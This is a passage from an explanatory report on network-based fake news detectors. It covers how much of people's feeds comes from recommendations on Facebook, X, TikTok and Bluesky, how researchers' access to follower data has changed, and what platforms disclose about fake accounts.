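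Schroeder and colleagues present much of this as a projection, and the evidence from earlier campaigns is less alarming. During the Russian operation on Twitter in 2016, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. The studies of supersharers found that most of the false news in 2020 came from people who persistently retweeted by hand. Schroeder and colleagues propose that platforms scan continuously for abnormal coordination, with public audits, and test their detectors on simulated swarms. They expect attackers to adapt, so the aim would be to make campaigns more expensive and easier to discover.

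### What feeds show besides followed accounts

Even if every account is honest, follow links are informative partly because they determine what people see. In 2016, a person's Twitter feed came largely from the accounts they followed. Most large platforms now add posts that an algorithm predicts the user will like, including posts from accounts the user doesn't follow.

Facebook publishes the clearest figures on where the posts in people's feeds come from. According to Meta's *Introducing the Widely Viewed Content Report* (2021), 57% of the posts Americans saw in their Feed came from family and friends. The table uses the more detailed categories in Meta's *Widely Viewed Content Report* (2024 and 2026).

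| Source of US Feed views | July–September 2024 | January–March 2026 | April–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts and groups the user isn't connected to | 31.9% | 39.0% | 36.6% |
| Friends | 30.6% | 19.2% | 20.2% |
| Groups the user joined | 14.7% | 14.3% | 14.6% |
| Pages and people followed publicly | 11.2% | 14.7% | 14.8% |
| Other | 11.6% | 12.8% | 13.8% |

The categories can overlap, and Meta counts each view in the first one that fits, starting with recommended content, according to the companion guide to its *Widely Viewed Content Report*. The report covers only the Feed. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, in *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), found that the most-used part of Facebook is Reels, short videos that all come from accounts the viewer isn't connected to. Americans spent 17% of their Facebook time and 7% of their Instagram time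 on content from friends. The rest includes time spent on content from celebrities and outlets that people follow, so these figures don't give the share from unfollowed accounts.

There is less evidence for other platforms. According to the court, people spend more than 70% of their TikTok time on the For You page, which selects videos by predicted interest. That page can include videos from accounts they follow, so videos from strangers don't necessarily take up that much of their time. Threads also mixes recommended posts into its main feed, but Meta doesn't seem to have published what share of the feed they make up.

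In March 2023 Twitter said that about half of the average For You feed came from accounts the user didn't follow. X has since released newer code without updating that figure. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) traced how the code published in 2025 builds a feed. The code gathers about 1,700 candidate posts from followed and unfollowed accounts, predicts how the user will react to each, and can then lower the scores of posts from unfollowed accounts.

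X's next release came on January 20, 2026 (PPC Land, 2026). According to its documentation, one component collects recent posts from accounts the user follows (X, 2026). Another turns the user's history of likes, replies and reposts into an embedding, then searches the whole platform for posts with similar embeddings. A model based on Grok, the language model from X's sister company xAI, ranks both sets together.

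News links are a partial exception to the trend on Facebook. Only 1.1% of Feed views in the spring of 2026 were of posts with a link to an outside site, down from 3.0% in the summer of 2024, but about four fifths of the 2026 views still came from friends, joined groups or followed pages. The drop in link views is a problem for detectors like UNES and that of Monti and colleagues, which identify a story by its web address. A video that retells the same story has no address to match.

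### What recommendations do to the signal

Recommendations weaken the signal if they show a story to communities that wouldn't otherwise have seen it. In the example, community A supplies 70% of the sharers of false stories and 30% of the sharers of true ones. Suppose that some of the sharers found the story through recommendations that reach A and B equally, so that those sharers split evenly:

| Sharers who found the story through recommendations | Share from A among sharers of false / true stories | Factor for each sharer from A | Independent sharers needed, on average, to reach 93% |
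|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% / 30% | 2.33 | 8 |
| 37% | 63% / 37% | 1.67 | 20 |
| 50% | 60% / 40% | 1.50 | 31 |
| 75% | 55% / 45% | 1.22 | 127 |

Facebook's 37% is a share of views, not sharers, so the second row is only illustrative. Assuming equal reach is also pessimistic, because algorithms choose people with similar histories. If X recommends a false story mainly to people who liked earlier false stories, the story's sharers may be more alike than people who follow each other. Follow links would then capture only part of that similarity. A record of who engages with the same posts might capture more.

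Some evidence suggests that follow links still mattered after Twitter introduced ranking. Duskin, Schafer and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew*, ran 20 automated accounts during the 2022 US midterm elections and analysed 18 of them. Each began by following one Senate candidate and then followed more accounts twice a day. The researchers compared each account's algorithmic feed with its chronological one. The politics of the followed accounts was the best predictor of the feed's slant. The algorithm added a small shift to the right and showed more tweets about election rumours to accounts with right-leaning or neutral networks.

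The automated accounts never liked, replied to or reposted anything, so Twitter had little besides their follow links to base their feeds on. Many real users also only read, but a fake news detector assesses people who share. Sharers give the algorithm plenty of other information, and X's current model learns from that kind of activity. Follow links therefore probably explain less of what sharers see now than they explained of the automated accounts' feeds.

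The distinction between followed and unfollowed accounts is also less clear than the percentages suggest, because posts from unfollowed accounts can still reach users through the accounts they follow. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), a study of Twitter before it became X, found that about 39% of the accounts in participants' chronological feeds were ones they didn't follow, which appeared because a followed account had retweeted them. In the engagement-ranked feed, right-leaning accounts appeared more often than participants' follows would predict, and left-leaning accounts less often.

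Recommendations also introduce errors into reconstructed cascades. In the four-account network near the start, researchers would assume that D reposted from C, because D follows C and C was the latest to post. If D saw A's post in a recommended feed instead, that link would wrongly suggest that the story travelled from person to person.

### Collecting follower lists after 2023

Researchers had incomplete follower data even when it was free. Su and colleagues, for example, limited each list to 5,000 accounts. In early 2023 Twitter ended free access to its data and began selling subscriptions, some of them far beyond most academic budgets.

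*Follow Nudges without Budges* (2025) describes how closed follower data hampered a field experiment with 20,000 people who followed misinformation accounts. The researchers wanted to see whether participants would start following accounts like the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's. X's data interface no longer gave them follower lists, so they tried to follow all the participants themselves and watch a page that lists mutual connections. X allowed only 400 new follows a day, so following everyone would have taken 50 days, and it stopped them at 5,000 until enough people followed back. It also froze several of their accounts. They gave up on the method, although they could have found the answer with a free request to the old interface. The same limits presumably make it harder to run fake accounts, so a platform can't simply lift them for everyone.

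Older datasets become less complete over time. Twitter's rules generally let researchers share tweet IDs but not the tweets themselves, so each new team had to download the tweets again, and any that users or Twitter had deleted were missing. Su and colleagues had to rebuild the FANG collection this way. The losses aren't random, because platforms suspend some kinds of account more than others. In the sample that Mosleh, Yang and colleagues studied, Twitter suspended Trump supporters far more often than Biden supporters after the 2020 election. A dataset rebuilt afterwards would underrepresent Trump supporters and probably lack some of the heaviest sharers of low-quality links.

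Saved copies of follower data, such as the file behind the MC-Fake dataset, are therefore the main way to repeat the early experiments. These copies can show whether a result was correct for Twitter at the time, but not whether it still holds.

### Legal access in Europe and open data on Bluesky

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal right to data from platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The research must help identify or understand systemic risks, such as threats to elections, or assess what platforms do to reduce them. Researchers must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and protect the data. If they meet these conditions, the platform must let them use data that is already public on its site.

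Vetted researchers can also request non-public data through a national regulator. This route opened on October 29, 2025, when the European Commission's detailed rules took effect. The rules list relationship networks and records of what individual users saw as examples of data researchers can request. These are the two kinds of data an outsider would need to test a follower-based detector properly. Platforms can ask the regulator to change a request if they don't have the data, or if sharing it would seriously endanger security or trade secrets. European privacy law still applies, including its protection of political opinions.

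The Commission has enforced the part about public data. In October 2025 it announced preliminary findings that Meta and TikTok had made it too burdensome for researchers to request such data. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly because X's terms forbade researchers to collect public data themselves and its application process created unnecessary obstacles. Fines alone don't give researchers access to follower lists, and nobody seems to have published a test of a network-only detector that used the new route.

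Each follow on Bluesky is a public record with a date, and anyone can download these records free of charge without applying for access. A researcher who logs them continuously can reconstruct the network as it stood when a story appeared, which Su and colleagues couldn't do. Outsiders can also study Bluesky's feeds. *Whose Posts Get Ranked* (2026) compared more than 58,000 pairs of posts with identical text in the platform's custom feeds, which users can build themselves. The better-ranked copy received 66% of the pair's exposure on average. Authors whose posts the feed had not shown before did worse with the same text, so position in a feed depends on more than content.

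Bluesky doesn't have many false stories to train a detector on. Nogara and colleagues found that links to low-credibility sites were rare there and that ten accounts posted most of them, so a detector could score well by learning to recognise those accounts. Bluesky's open data also includes any activity from fake accounts. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues bought engagement there, and all of it was still visible after four weeks.

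### What platforms can test and what they disclose

A platform has data that would settle many of the doubts about these detectors. It has a record of which post a person was looking at when they reposted, so it doesn't have to guess the shape of a cascade. It has complete follower lists, can record when each link began, and can see which stories people saw but didn't share. It can also see technical traces, such as many accounts signing in from the same device, that help identify a single operator. With this data, a platform could compare follow links, sharing histories and recommendation records on the same stories, and measure the false-alarm rate in each community.

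Twitter was especially well placed to test the detector on its own data, because in June 2019 it bought Fabula AI, the start-up where Monti and colleagues all worked. Twitter said the team's research on graphs would help improve its recommendations and the health of conversations, but it doesn't seem to have published any results from such a test.

X's current documentation mentions follow links only as an input to ranking. The system looks up whom a user follows and which follows are mutual, and calculates a mutual-follow score for candidate posts. Separate components classify and remove spam. The documentation doesn't describe estimating whether a story is true from who shares it. Outsiders can't rule out that the ranking model has learned something similar, though. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* points out that any preferences are now inside a trained model, whereas earlier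 versions had readable rules. The 2025 release also left out some services that the code calls, such as the user database.

Platforms disclose more about fake accounts, though unevenly. TikTok publishes details of the covert influence operations it removes, and it was the only company to discuss the NATO results with the researchers. It removed the fake activity on the posts they showed it but left similar activity on the posts they had not shown it. Meta reports how many fake accounts it removes from Facebook but gives no equivalent figure for Instagram, and X published no update during the test. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) sets out revised rules on coordinated inauthentic behaviour, which let genuine groups and pages stay online after an operation has targeted or taken them over. A connection to a fake account is not proof of involvement, so a detector based on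 follow links would need a similar safeguard.
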